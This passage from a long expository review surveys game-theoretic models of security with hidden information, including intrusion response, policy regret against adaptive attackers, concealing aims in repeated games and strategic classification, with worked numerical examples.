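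Zero-sum games allow a solution to this problem. *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (2020) describes an imaginary planner who knows both players' strategies but sees nothing of the play. The planner can plan optimally using only the probabilities of what both players may have done and seen, called the *occupancy state*. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) presents the first solver of this kind that provably gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time. However, the planner has to track many possible histories. If each side receives one yes-or-no signal an hour, there are about a million combinations of signals after ten hours.

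The problem is much simpler in a *one-sided* game, where one player sees everything, including the other's actions and observations. An attacker who sees the alert can repeat the defender's calculation, and so knows that the defender's belief is now 0.25. That belief and the state together summarise the play so far. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) uses this to solve a game in which a team of pursuers hunts an evader who always knows where they are. Strategies depend on the pursuers' positions and their belief about the evader's position, but not on the moves that led there. Zhang and colleagues' game of hidden intent has a similar structure.

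### When each side has a secret

Information is *nested* if one player knows everything the other knows, as in a one-sided game. In many security problems, each side knows something the other does not.

Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues (2018), in *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking*, study a defence that tags data from suspicious sources, follows it through a computer system and checks it against security rules at certain points, called traps. Tagging everything would slow the system and cause false alarms, so the defender has to choose what to tag, where to put traps and which rules to apply. The attacker moves through the system in stages, with different targets at each stage. Both players know the map of processes and files, but only the defender knows the tags, traps and rules, and only the attacker knows which stage it has reached.

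The number of states grows quickly. Moothedath and colleagues' formula gives 163,841 states for a system with ten processes and files, two stages and two entry points. They limit both players to strategies that depend only on the current state, not on past observations. Even then, they compute a correlated equilibrium for attacks with several stages, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, and their strategies are only locally optimal.

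The game in *Sensor-Reveal Games* is small enough to solve exactly. One of its examples is a ship that may be fishing illegally. The crew can switch off the transmitter that broadcasts the ship's position, which hides its path but makes a rescue harder. In the model, the crew decides whether to fish illegally and which sensor the defender will receive, without knowing what that sensor will report. The defender sees which sensor it is and what it reports, but not what the ship is doing.

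For one set of numbers from Hespanha and Garagić, the sensor raises an alarm for 90% of illegal trips and 20% of legal ones. A false accusation costs the defender 1.5 and a missed offence costs it 1. Illegal fishing earns the ship 1.1, getting caught costs it 1, and it gains 2 from a false accusation. In equilibrium, the ship fishes illegally a quarter of the time. The defender follows the sensor 85% of the time and otherwise lets the ship go whatever the sensor reports. After an alarm, it believes with probability

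(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.6

that the ship is guilty. At this belief, accusing the ship and letting it go both cost the defender 0.6 on average, so it is willing to randomise.

The same formulas show when the ship should switch off its transmitter to deny the defender the good sensor. With the good sensor described above, the ship gains 0.34 on average. Suppose that without the transmitter the defender has only a poor sensor, which raises an alarm for 50% of illegal trips and 40% of legal ones. The ship's average gain then doubles to 0.68, and the defender's average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.55. The ship therefore benefits from switching off if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.34. The lack of nesting causes little difficulty here because there is only one round and the defender can analyse each sensor separately.

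*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who uploads stolen files from a computer that an employee also uses. The defender sees only their combined uploads for each hour. The attacker knows the detector and the employee's usual habits, but not what the employee will upload in that hour. In a test on real network data, an attacker could extract data 50% faster against the best standard anomaly detector than against the paper's detector, which was trained with the attacker's aims in mind. The standard detectors look only for unusual activity and do not account for the greater value of large uploads to the attacker. The test assumed that the attacker knew the detector, and it used only three features of the data.

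### Responding to an intrusion with the wrong model

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who takes over a company's servers one at a time. The state is the number of servers the attacker controls. At each step, the attacker either waits or tries to take another server, which succeeds with a fixed probability. The defender either waits or recovers the servers. Recovery resets the number to zero but interrupts service, and it carries a larger penalty if there was no intrusion. The penalty for waiting grows with the number of servers the attacker controls. The game is zero-sum.

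The defender sees only a weighted count of security alerts. The attacker sees the alerts, the state and everything the defender has done, so the game is one-sided. The defender's new belief that the attacker holds s servers is

b′(s) = z(o | s) × Σ b(s₀) π(a | s₀, b) f(s | s₀, d, a) / P(o),

summed over the possible previous states s₀ and attacker actions a. Here z(o | s) is the probability of the observed alerts o in state s, π is the attacker's strategy, and f is the probability of moving from s₀ to s when the defender takes action d. P(o) is the overall probability of the alerts, which makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

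In an example with a single server, an alert occurs with probability 0.6 if the attacker holds the server and 0.2 otherwise. The defender has just waited, and had put the probability that the attacker holds the server at 0.1. If the attacker tries to take the server at every step and succeeds with probability 0.2, that probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 before any alert, and to 0.54 after one. A defender who assumed that the attacker had also waited would put it at only 0.25 after an alert, as in the earlier calculation.

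With one server, the defender should recover it as soon as its belief that the server is compromised reaches a threshold. If the attacker always strikes when the defender is sure the server is clean, the attacker's best response is to attack only while the defender's belief is below a threshold of its own. In the paper's example, the defender's expected loss is highest at a belief of about 0.35, because at higher beliefs a recovery is less likely to be wasted.

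The full problem is still hard with one-sided observation. Hammar and colleagues call computing the equilibrium generally intractable, and the standard method did not converge in their comparison. The equilibrium also assumes that both players have the right model of the game. As an example of a wrong model, they cite the response to NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017 and was meant to destroy. Many organisations responded as they would to ransomware, which it resembled, and this delayed effective responses.

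Their alternative is *conjectural online learning*. A conjecture is a guess about the game, such as how often attacks succeed or how many steps ahead the attacker plans. The defender has a list of possible conjectures, with a probability for each, and the truth may not be on the list. At each step it does the following:

1. It observes the alerts and updates the probabilities of its conjectures by Bayes' rule.
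2. It draws a conjecture at random according to these probabilities.
3. It updates its belief about the servers, using its latest prediction of the attacker's strategy.
4. It works out what the attacker would do next if the conjecture were true.
5. It looks a few steps ahead and picks the action that seems best, again as if the conjecture were true.

The attacker learns in a similar way, but Hammar and colleagues assume that it also knows the defender's conjectures and how far ahead the defender plans.

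They prove that if the real game stays the same, the defender's probabilities concentrate over time on the conjectures that best predict what it observes. Misfit is measured by the average of ln(P/Q), where P is the true probability of an observation and Q is its probability under the conjecture. Suppose the real false-alarm rate is 0.2, but the defender considers only 0.1 and 0.4. In a period that it knows is free of attacks, the misfit is 0.044 for 0.1 and 0.092 for 0.4, so more data of this kind makes the defender more certain of 0.1, even though that rate is wrong. In the alert calculation, it would then raise its belief to 0.38 after an alert instead of 0.25.

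Hammar and colleagues tested the method in four simulated scenarios and one on a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers. The defender took 5 steps to work out whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, and 18 to work out whether the network had 9 or 12 clients. The defender's costs rose with the error in its conjecture. When the number of clients changed at every step, its probabilities never settled. They settled in the two scenarios where the truth was missing from the list, as the theory predicts. However, Hammar and colleagues give no costs for those scenarios, so we don't know how much a wrong list hurt the defender.

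Learning times ranged from 7 minutes, with two conjectures about the attacker's planning, to 195 minutes, with four conjectures and 192 possible models. Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour, took about 4,800 minutes to nearly converge. Hammar and colleagues warn against comparing these times directly, because the methods are designed to find different equilibria and rest on different assumptions about what the players know.

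On the virtual network, they compared their method with Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, under two fixed blocking rules. Halfway through the test, the meaning of the alerts changed:

| Share of traffic that triggers a medium-priority alert | Clients | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before step 50 | 10% | 30% |
| From step 50 | 30% | 10% |

Medium-priority alerts at first indicated an attack and later indicated an ordinary client. The learning defender adapted to this change. It and the stricter Snort rule were among the best at stopping attack traffic, and it and the more lenient rule were among the best at letting clients through. But the defender's list of conjectures included both alert patterns, and the attacker attacked at every step, so the test shows that the defender can adapt to a changing network but not that it can adapt to an intelligent opponent.

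### The attacker who sees everything

Hammar and colleagues give three reasons for letting the attacker see everything: the assumption fits insiders, defenders generally don't know what an attacker can see, and the game becomes easier to solve. The third reason is a convenience for the modeller and isn't evidence about attackers. The assumption remains common, and *CSLE* (2026), a platform for training automated security systems, also uses it.

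There is a good argument for treating a fully informed attacker as the worst case. According to *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (Khakpour and Parker, 2022), a defender who wins against a fully informed attacker also wins against a partly informed one. As with white-box access, an attacker can always ignore information it doesn't need.

Assuming a well-informed attacker can make a defence look worse than it is. In the two-target game, the defender's best result was a loss of 1 when the attacker could see the guard and 2/3 when it couldn't. The attacker in Hammar and colleagues' game sees every alert, so it can time its moves according to what the defender believes. An intruder who can't read the company's alerts can't do this, so the equilibrium cost is an upper limit on the damage that intruder can do.

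It is unclear how much the assumption overstates the threat in practice. Hammar and colleagues leave less capable attackers to future work. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) separately models attackers who know exactly where the defences are and attackers who know only the probabilities of where they are, because what attackers can find out depends on their skill and the defender's secrecy.

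The worst-case assumption that the attacker is well informed also covers only what the attacker can see, so it does not protect a defender against types of attack missing from the defender's model.

### When looking gives you away

In the games so far, observations arrive without the player having to ask for them. In practice a player may have to go and get them, and this can reveal something to the opponent. La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Communication under Threat*, study this with a pursuer who chases an evader across a flat map. Normally neither knows where the other is. At any step, the pursuer can query the evader's position, and both then learn the other's position with some random error. The evader also shoots, and it hits with probability

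2^(−r/R),

where r is the distance between them and R is the distance at which half the shots hit. At a distance of 3R, a single query is fatal one time in eight, but four of them are fatal 41% of the time. The pursuer wins if it gets close enough to catch the evader, and loses if it is shot or runs out of time.

Both players learned to move by reinforcement learning. The pursuer, which La Gatta and colleagues called SHADOW, also learned when to query and had a module that predicted where the evader was between queries. They compared it with fixed schedules and other learning methods in 500 games each, always against a SHADOW evader. The table shows some of the results.

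| When the pursuer queries | Wins | Shot | Out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
| Every 20 steps | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| When P-DQN, another learning method, chooses | 39.6% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| When SHADOW chooses | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

A pursuer that queried every five steps did no better than one that never queried. P-DQN learned to be cautious and was rarely shot, but it usually ran out of time.

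SHADOW won 4.4 percentage points more often than the best fixed schedule. La Gatta and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.013), but in a simple comparison of win counts (310 against 288), a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six. SHADOW's more convincing advantage is that it didn't need anyone to find the right interval, whereas lengthening the schedule's interval from 40 to 50 steps cut its wins by more than half. La Gatta and colleagues attribute this drop to the evader getting out of reach during the extra ten steps, though a drop this sudden could also reflect differences in training.

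The value of information to the pursuer is measured by dividing the pursuer's average payoff when queries carry no extra penalty by the average number of queries. For example, a pursuer who earns 100 points per game with four queries would break even if each query carried an extra penalty of 25 points.

| Who can predict the other's position | Value of a query |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 31.5 |
| Only the pursuer | 52.1 |
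| Only the evader | 13.1 |
| Both | 42.3 |

Prediction makes a query more valuable to the pursuer because the pursuer can use the answer for longer. When only the pursuer had the prediction module, its win rate rose from 47.2% to 62%, and the average time between queries rose from 10 steps to 39. But a query also reveals the pursuer's position to the evader, and an evader that can predict makes better use of that information.

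The pursuer's success also depended on how the evader was trained. SHADOW won 37% of its games against an evader trained with P-DQN. Against one trained with LIAM, another method that models the opponent, it won 29%, slightly less than the 32% for a pursuer that queried on a fixed schedule.

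## What does it mean for an opponent to adapt, and what can be guaranteed against one?

Researchers call an attacker "adaptive" in two senses. In game theory, an adaptive opponent bases its moves on what happened earlier in the game, like a spammer who rewords every message that bounces. In machine-learning papers, an "adaptive attack" usually means one designed against a particular defence. *Defence-specific attack* is a clearer name, because such an attacker need not react to anything. For example, it can study a stolen copy of the spam filter, write one message that gets through, and send it a million times.

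An attacker can have either property without the other:

| | Same moves whatever the defender does | Moves depend on earlier play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not designed for this defence | A spammer resends last year's messages | A spammer rewords whatever bounces |
| Designed for this defence | A spammer optimises a message against a copy of the filter and sends it unchanged | A spammer with a copy of the filter optimises again after each update |

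A defence-specific attacker is the follower in a commitment game, which can end after one round. An attacker needs at least two rounds to react, and its reactions create a new problem for the defender, whose current move can change the attacks it faces later.

### Regret and policy regret

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) studies this problem over T rounds. In round t, the defender picks an action Xₜ, possibly at random, and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. It sees only this loss, not the losses its other actions would have produced. The loss function fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) depends on all the defender's actions so far, so it already includes the opponent's reactions. An opponent is *oblivious* if the loss depends only on the latest action, xₜ. Such an opponent may still have planned its moves with full knowledge of the defender's algorithm, but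 not of the algorithm's random draws.

The usual measure of success is *regret*, which compares the defender's loss with that of the best single action y:

regret = max over y of E[ Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ].

Suppose an oblivious attacker in the two-target game hits A four times and B six times in ten rounds. A defender who always guarded A would have lost 6, and one who always guarded B would have lost 8. A defender who lost 7 therefore has a regret of 1. EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing among k actions, has a regret of at most √(7Tk ln k) over T rounds, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on.

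This formula has a flaw when the opponent reacts. In the second term, the defender plays y in round t, but the opponent is still reacting to the actions X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁ that the defender really took. Nobody could ever be in that situation. Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the defender's loss with what it would have lost by playing y from the start, with the opponent reacting to that:

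policy regret = E[ Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal against an oblivious opponent, but they can differ greatly against one that responds to past actions. Suppose an extortionist tests a company once and returns every month if the company pays. The company loses nothing in the first round. If it paid in that round, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it never loses anything. Its ordinary regret is zero because all actions give the same loss in any given round. But if it pays in the first round with probability p > 0, its expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while refusing from the start would have led to no loss. Its policy regret is therefore p(T − 1), which grows with every round.

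No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Every defender has some first action that it takes with positive probability, and an opponent can punish the defender in every later round for starting with that action. With two actions, the defender starts with one of them with probability at least 1/2, so some opponent causes a policy regret of at least (T − 1)/2. An algorithm can even achieve low standard regret by making its own situation worse. If some action always provokes the opponent into giving every option a loss of 1 in the next round, a defender who keeps repeating it has almost no standard regret, because all its alternatives are equally bad.

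In a game with a fixed payoff table, low regret guarantees a defender roughly the value of the game, even against an adaptive attacker. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) therefore goes a little too far, for these games, in concluding that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. In the two-target game, guarding A two times in three loses 2/3 per round on average, whatever the attacker does. Against the same attacks, the best single guard position in hindsight loses no more than this mixture, so a defender with low regret loses at most slightly more than 2/3 per round. Low regret doesn't show whether the defender could have done better by getting this particular attacker to behave differently.

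### What a limited memory restores

An opponent that eventually forgets can't punish one mistake forever. Arora and colleagues call an opponent *m-memory-bounded* if the loss depends only on the defender's current action and the previous m actions. An oblivious opponent has m = 0. An opponent with m = 1 can represent a penalty for switching actions.

Against such an opponent, the defender can convert any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret. The defender divides the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The algorithm picks one action for each batch, and the defender repeats it throughout. The algorithm then treats the batch's average loss as the loss from a single round. During the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous action. After that, it behaves as if the defender had always played the current one.

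If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the middle term, which comes from the opponent's reactions to earlier batches, but they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, the best compromise is a batch length proportional to the cube root of T. The policy regret is then at most about (m + 1) × (7k ln k)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so the regret per round again shrinks to zero as T grows.

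The per-round bound shrinks slowly. With two actions, it falls to 0.1 after about 78,000 rounds when m = 1 and after about 9.7 million when m = 9. Arora and colleagues did not know whether their bounds were the best possible or whether EXP3 needed the batches.

### Hiding an aim for many rounds

So far, the defender has not tried to learn what the opponent wants. Suppose the attacker again has one of two equally likely types, one that values only target A, at 2, and one that values only target B, at 1. The same attacker now returns round after round. The defender sees which target it attacks each time, but not how much the attack was worth to it. (If the defender saw that too, an unguarded attack on A that brought the attacker nothing would reveal that it wanted B.) Over a long series of rounds, the attacker's average gain depends on what the defender can find out:

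| What the defender knows | Attacker's average gain per round |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker's aim | 0 |
| Which target the attacker hit in each earlier round | 1/3 |
| Nothing about earlier attacks | 1/2 |

The top and bottom rows are the same as in a single round.

In the middle row, an attacker that always attacks the target it wants does badly. It gains 1/2 on average in the first round, but that attack reveals its type, and it gains nothing afterwards. It does better by attacking A with the same probability whichever type it is, so that the defender learns nothing from its attacks. Attacking A when it is unguarded gains 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1, and attacking B when it is unguarded gains 1/2 on average. These averages are half the target values in the original two-target game, so the attacker should attack A one time in three, and its average gain is half of 2/3,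 or 1/3.

To conceal its aim, an attacker who wants A wastes two thirds of its attacks on B. If the defender guards A two thirds of the time, this attacker gains only 2/9 per round, while an attacker who wants B gains 4/9. Both still gain more than they would if the defender knew their aim.

An attacker might also reveal part of its aim. Aumann and Maschler worked out how much it should reveal, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) describes as the origin of the field. Let μ be the defender's probability that the attacker wants A, and let u(μ) be the value of the game in which the attacker ignores its own type. In the example,

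u(μ) = 2μ(1 − μ) / (1 + μ).

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out the argument in a form that can be applied here:

1. By never using its information, the attacker guarantees itself u(μ) per round.
2. It can also use its first move as a signal. For example, if an attacker who wants A hits A with probability 3/4, and one who wants B does so with probability 1/4, the defender's belief moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, with equal probability. The attacker can produce any set of beliefs in this way, as long as their average is the original belief.
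3. If it then ignores its type for the rest of the game, it gains the average of u over the new beliefs. The best it can achieve by choosing the signal well is *cav u*, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. (The graph of a concave function never dips below a straight line between two of its points.)
4. It can't do better in the long run. Every time it uses its information, the defender's belief moves, and beliefs can't keep moving forever. With two equally likely types, the defender's probability changes by at most 1/(2√T) per round on average over T rounds, or 0.05 over 100 rounds. In nearly all rounds of a long game, the attacker is therefore playing almost as if it had no information, and it gains about u at whatever belief the defender has reached. The average of this over all possible final beliefs is at most cav u.

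The long-run value of the game is therefore cav u. In the two-target example, u is already concave, so the attacker should reveal nothing. The signal in step 2 would give the attacker (0.30 + 0.21)/2, or about 0.26 per round, compared with 0.33 if it reveals nothing.

In other games, the informed player gains by revealing some information. In Renault's example, the informed player picks a row and the other player picks a column. The table shows the informed player's payoffs in two equally likely states, a and b.

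| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top, in state a | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom, in state a | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Top, in state b | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom, in state b | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player reveals the state, the other player picks middle in state a and left in state b, and the payoff is 0. If it reveals nothing, the other player picks right, which also pays 0 on average. The informed player should instead choose one row at the start and play it in every round, picking top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. After seeing top, the other player believes the state is a with probability 3/4. Left then pays the informed player 3 on average, and middle and right each pay 1, so the informed player gets at least 1 on average in every round.

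*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) shows that one early signal is enough in a much larger class of games. The result covers any payoff that stays the same when a finite number of rounds change, such as a long-run average. If the informed player revealed its information bit by bit, its opponent could wait for all of it without losing any payoff. The result excludes discounted payoffs, which give more weight to early rounds, so it doesn't apply to an impatient attacker.

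### How the defender can hold the attacker to 1/3

Step 4 shows that the attacker can't gain more than cav u against a defender who updates its beliefs correctly. To do this, the defender must know the attacker's strategy. Aumann and Maschler also found a defence that works without this knowledge, which is easy to write down for the two-target game.

The defender keeps two running averages: the amount per round that an attacker who wants A would have gained from the attacks so far, and the amount that one who wants B would have gained. It can calculate both, since it knows which target the attacker hit and where the guard was. It then tries to keep the first at or below 2/9 and the second at or below 4/9, which are the gains of the two types when they conceal their aims. If the averages exceed these limits by a and b (counting an average below its limit as an excess of 0), the defender guards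 A in the next round with probability

2a / (2a + b).

If neither average is above its limit, the defender can put the guard anywhere. A theorem of Blackwell's implies that any amount by which either average exceeds its limit shrinks to zero over time, whatever the attacker does. The defender therefore holds either type of attacker to its limit in the long run, and the average over both types is 1/3.

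The limits of 2/9 and 4/9 depend on both types being equally common. A defender who doesn't know how common they are can set both limits to 0.343, the highest value that u reaches, and hold either type to that amount. In a single round, the lowest limit it could guarantee against both types was 2/3. Watching the attacker therefore roughly halves the defender's worst case, without a shared prior.

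This defence works because each round has a payoff that the defender can add to a total. Castellon Koltun and colleagues also study long-run payoffs that can't be divided up by round. The defence they construct for these games requires knowing the attacker's strategy. They also give an example in which the game has no value, meaning that the most the attacker can guarantee itself is less than the least the defender can hold it to. According to *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012), games with ordinary average payoffs can also lack a value if each side has private information, as in the earlier game with hidden traps.

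### Short games and rare sightings

In a game of known length, the attacker can hide its aim until the last round and then go for its target. Over T rounds, this guarantees it a total of (T − 1)/3 + 1/2. A better strategy may exist, but *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* cites a general result that an informed player's total exceeds the long-run value by at most a constant times √T.

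Whether a strategy conceals the attacker's type depends on what the defender observes. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) restates Aumann and Maschler's theorem for players who see only signals of each other's actions. In this version, a strategy conceals the attacker's type if the signals have the same probabilities for every type. A defender who sees no attacks receives no signals, so the attacker can attack its target in every round without revealing anything, which is why it gains 1/2.

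Now suppose the defender sees each attack with a probability of 1%. The two types still produce signals with the same probabilities only if they attack A equally often, so in the long run the attacker again gains 1/3 per round. A small chance of being seen therefore makes as much difference as constant surveillance if the game lasts long enough. An attacker who attacks its target every round until it is first seen gains about 50 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ) in total, which is more than T/3 if the game has fewer than about 88 rounds. An intruder who expects to stay for a week should therefore behave differently from one who expects to stay for years, even against the same detector.

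### Reactive opponents in a hidden state

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) combines policy regret with the partially observable games used for network defence. Play consists of T episodes of H steps each. The defender follows one policy per episode and sees only signals of the state. The opponent chooses its policy for each episode in response to the defender's last m policies.

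Arora's algorithm works in stages:

1. It finds the model of the world and the opponent that best fits all the data so far, and keeps every model that fits almost as well.
2. It adopts the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models.
3. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes and discards the data, so that the opponent can settle into its response.
4. It continues with the same policy for up to twice as many episodes as the previous stage allowed, but stops early if the new data contradict the favourable model.

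The early stop is essential, because without it the algorithm can stay with a badly chosen policy for a large share of all episodes. With it, policy regret is at most on the order of

H√(βdT) + mH log T,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d measures how many different policies the algorithm may have to try before its predictions become reliable, and β grows with the number of possible models and with m. Arora also proves that no algorithm can do better than √(dT) in general. The proof uses a game with a fully visible state and an opponent that always does the same thing, so this part of the cost comes from ordinary trial and error. It doesn't establish how much regret an opponent's memory makes unavoidable.

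Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000, while the 2012 rate of T^(2/3) gives 10,000. The improvement relies on stronger assumptions. In the 2012 setting, the loss function could change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the opponent's memory was limited. In Arora's game, the opponent follows one fixed rule, and the true rule is among the models the algorithm considers. A run of observations must also be enough to tell different worlds apart.

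The most restrictive assumption for security is that a small change in the defender's policy causes only a small change in the opponent's response. The standard attacker in a security game violates this assumption. In the two-target game, an attacker who sees the guarding probabilities always attacks A if the defender guards it slightly less than two-thirds of the time, and always attacks B if the defender guards A slightly more than that. Arora also allows an opponent whose memory fades gradually, but that opponent must also respond smoothly.

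The algorithm may be impossible to run on a large problem, because planning in such games is intractable in general even when the model is known. The number d can also be huge. If each side can receive ten different signals and it takes three in a row to tell the worlds apart, the bound on d contains a factor of a million. Arora says the guarantees should be read separately from whether anyone can compute the policies.

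### Attackers whose number and strength vary

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits to change arbitrarily from round to round. In each round, the defender commits to a mixed strategy, and each attacker sees it and hits the targets that are best for it. These changes in the attackers may depend on past play, but not on the random draw the defender is about to make.

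Chen and colleagues prove that the defender's regret grows no faster than √T, even if the defender sees only the combined result of all attacks and not who carried them out. They also prove that no method can improve on √T in general. Earlier work assumed that each attacker could hit only one target, and its bounds for this kind of limited feedback were T^(2/3) or √T log T.

The proof relies on the fact that the defender's payoff from a strategy w is a weighted sum:

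payoff(w) = Σ (number of attackers of type k who hit l targets) × (payoff from w against one such attacker).

The defender knows what every type wants, so it can calculate the second factor in each term, and only the counts are unknown. With three types that hit up to four targets each, there are 12 counts, so the payoffs of at most 12 well-chosen strategies determine those of all the others. The defender can therefore learn about every strategy by trying only a few, without working out which type attacked.

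The defender must know the payoffs of every possible type, which it doesn't know in a game with a hidden aim. The bound also assumes that attackers play their best response to the current round. It still covers an attacker who imitates another type on the list, since types can change at will, but not behaviour that wouldn't be best for any listed type. Regret in this line of work normally treats the sequence of attackers as given, so ordinary regret doesn't count it as a missed opportunity if a different defence would have drawn fewer or weaker attackers.

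### How sophisticated is the opponent?

Opponents can also differ in how far ahead they reason. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. Players commonly use these models to estimate an opponent's level and then play the policy trained against that level.

This can be a mistake even when the probabilities are correct. As with the unreliable tip about the attacker's aim, a defender in the two-target game that thinks an attack on B has probability 0.6 should still guard A, because A is worth twice as much as B.

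*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar et al., 2026) tests whether it is better to identify the opponent's level or to learn directly which policy works best against it. Two pursuers, one flying above the buildings and one at the evader's height, try to catch an evader on a 25 × 25 grid before it reaches its destination. Buildings often hide the evader from view. The evader keeps one of nine levels throughout each episode, and the pursuers have nine policies, each trained against one of these levels. At every step, a selector chooses which policy to follow.

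| How the selector learned | What it tried to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From games between fixed pairs of policies | Identify the level, then use the matching policy | Lowest of the three |
| From games in which it made the choices itself | Identify the level, then use the matching policy | Higher |
| By reinforcement learning | Earn reward | Highest: 11.2% above the second method, 19.8% above the first |

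The best selector rarely used the policy that matched the evader's true level. Late in an episode, it did so about as often as a random choice would, or less. Kalanther and colleagues explain that each policy was trained to play from the start of an episode and may do badly when it takes over partway through. To test this, they revealed the evader's true level during the episode and switched to the matching policy. The later the switch, the worse the pursuers did, and when it came late enough, they did worse than the reward-trained selector, which never learned the level. The policies did have different strengths, since the matching ones won 32% more on average when they played from the start.

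The selector also did about as well as a policy trained from scratch against the same evaders, with 60% fewer training steps. That figure excludes the 340 million steps used to build the library of pursuers and evaders, though Kalanther and colleagues argue that both methods need them. All the results come from one simulated game, and the selector trained on the true mix of levels. No evader changed its level or reacted to being studied, so the opponents were of unknown skill but did not adapt in the sense of changing their policies.

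### The faster side follows

All these results assume a fixed order of moves. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that when both sides keep learning, how fast each learns relative to the other determines which one acts as the leader.

Their example is a spam filter. If it stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the messages that best get past it, so the filter is the leader, as in the usual model. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the filter in place when a spammer writes a message hardly matters, because a new one will soon respond to it. A sensible spammer then picks the message that does best after the filter has reacted, which makes the spammers the leaders and the filter the follower.

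Zrnic and colleagues prove that if both sides learn well and one is sufficiently slower than the other, play approaches one of the two Stackelberg equilibria, and which one depends on which side is slower. For the slower side, learning well means doing about as well as the best fixed choice would have done after the other side had reacted to it, which is the same comparison as in policy regret. The long wait between its moves gives the other side time to settle, as do the batches of Arora and colleagues.

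In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading. Without randomising, the defender in the two-target game loses 1 per round as the leader and 0 as the follower.

When interests are only partly opposed, both sides can prefer the same order of play. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a model predicts an outcome from a person's features, and people shift their features to raise their predictions. Suppose there is only one feature, with a true effect of size 1, and people can shift it by up to 2.

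| Who leads | How far people shift the feature | Gain in their prediction | Model's loss above the unavoidable minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| The people | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When people lead, they know that the model will give the feature less weight if they shift it too far, so they hold back, and both sides are better off. If people can't shift the feature by more than 1, it makes no difference who leads. In Zrnic and colleagues' simulations of a classifier, both sides also did better with people leading when large changes were possible, but the advantage disappeared when only small ones were.

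In the model, only the decision-maker can choose its speed, which suits an online platform with plenty of data and computing power. But an attacker who can test thousands of messages an hour can choose its speed too, and if the game is zero-sum, both sides then want to be faster. A company that retrains its filter once a day would be the follower against spammers who change their messages weekly and the leader against those who change them every minute.

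## What happens in simulations and human trials when only the information is varied?

In many of the experiments so far, something else changed along with the information. For example, the image attacks had different budgets, and the groups of debating models had different members. To isolate the effect of information, an experimenter has to keep the actions and payoffs fixed and change only what one side knows or sees. A thorough experiment then trains one defender for each class of attacker and tests every defender against every attacker.

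### Testing every defender against every attacker

The two-target game illustrates such a cross-test when both sides play perfectly. One defender always guards A because it prepares for an attacker who sees where the guard stands. Another guards A two times in three because it prepares for an attacker who knows only the probabilities. The table shows the defender's average loss.

| | Attacker sees the guard | Attacker knows only the probabilities |
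| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender always guards A | 1 | 1 |
| Defender guards A two times in three | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The defender loses 1/3 if it prepares for an attacker who can see the guard but faces one who knows only the probabilities, or the reverse. Because the two losses are equal here, the defender should prepare for whichever attacker is more likely.

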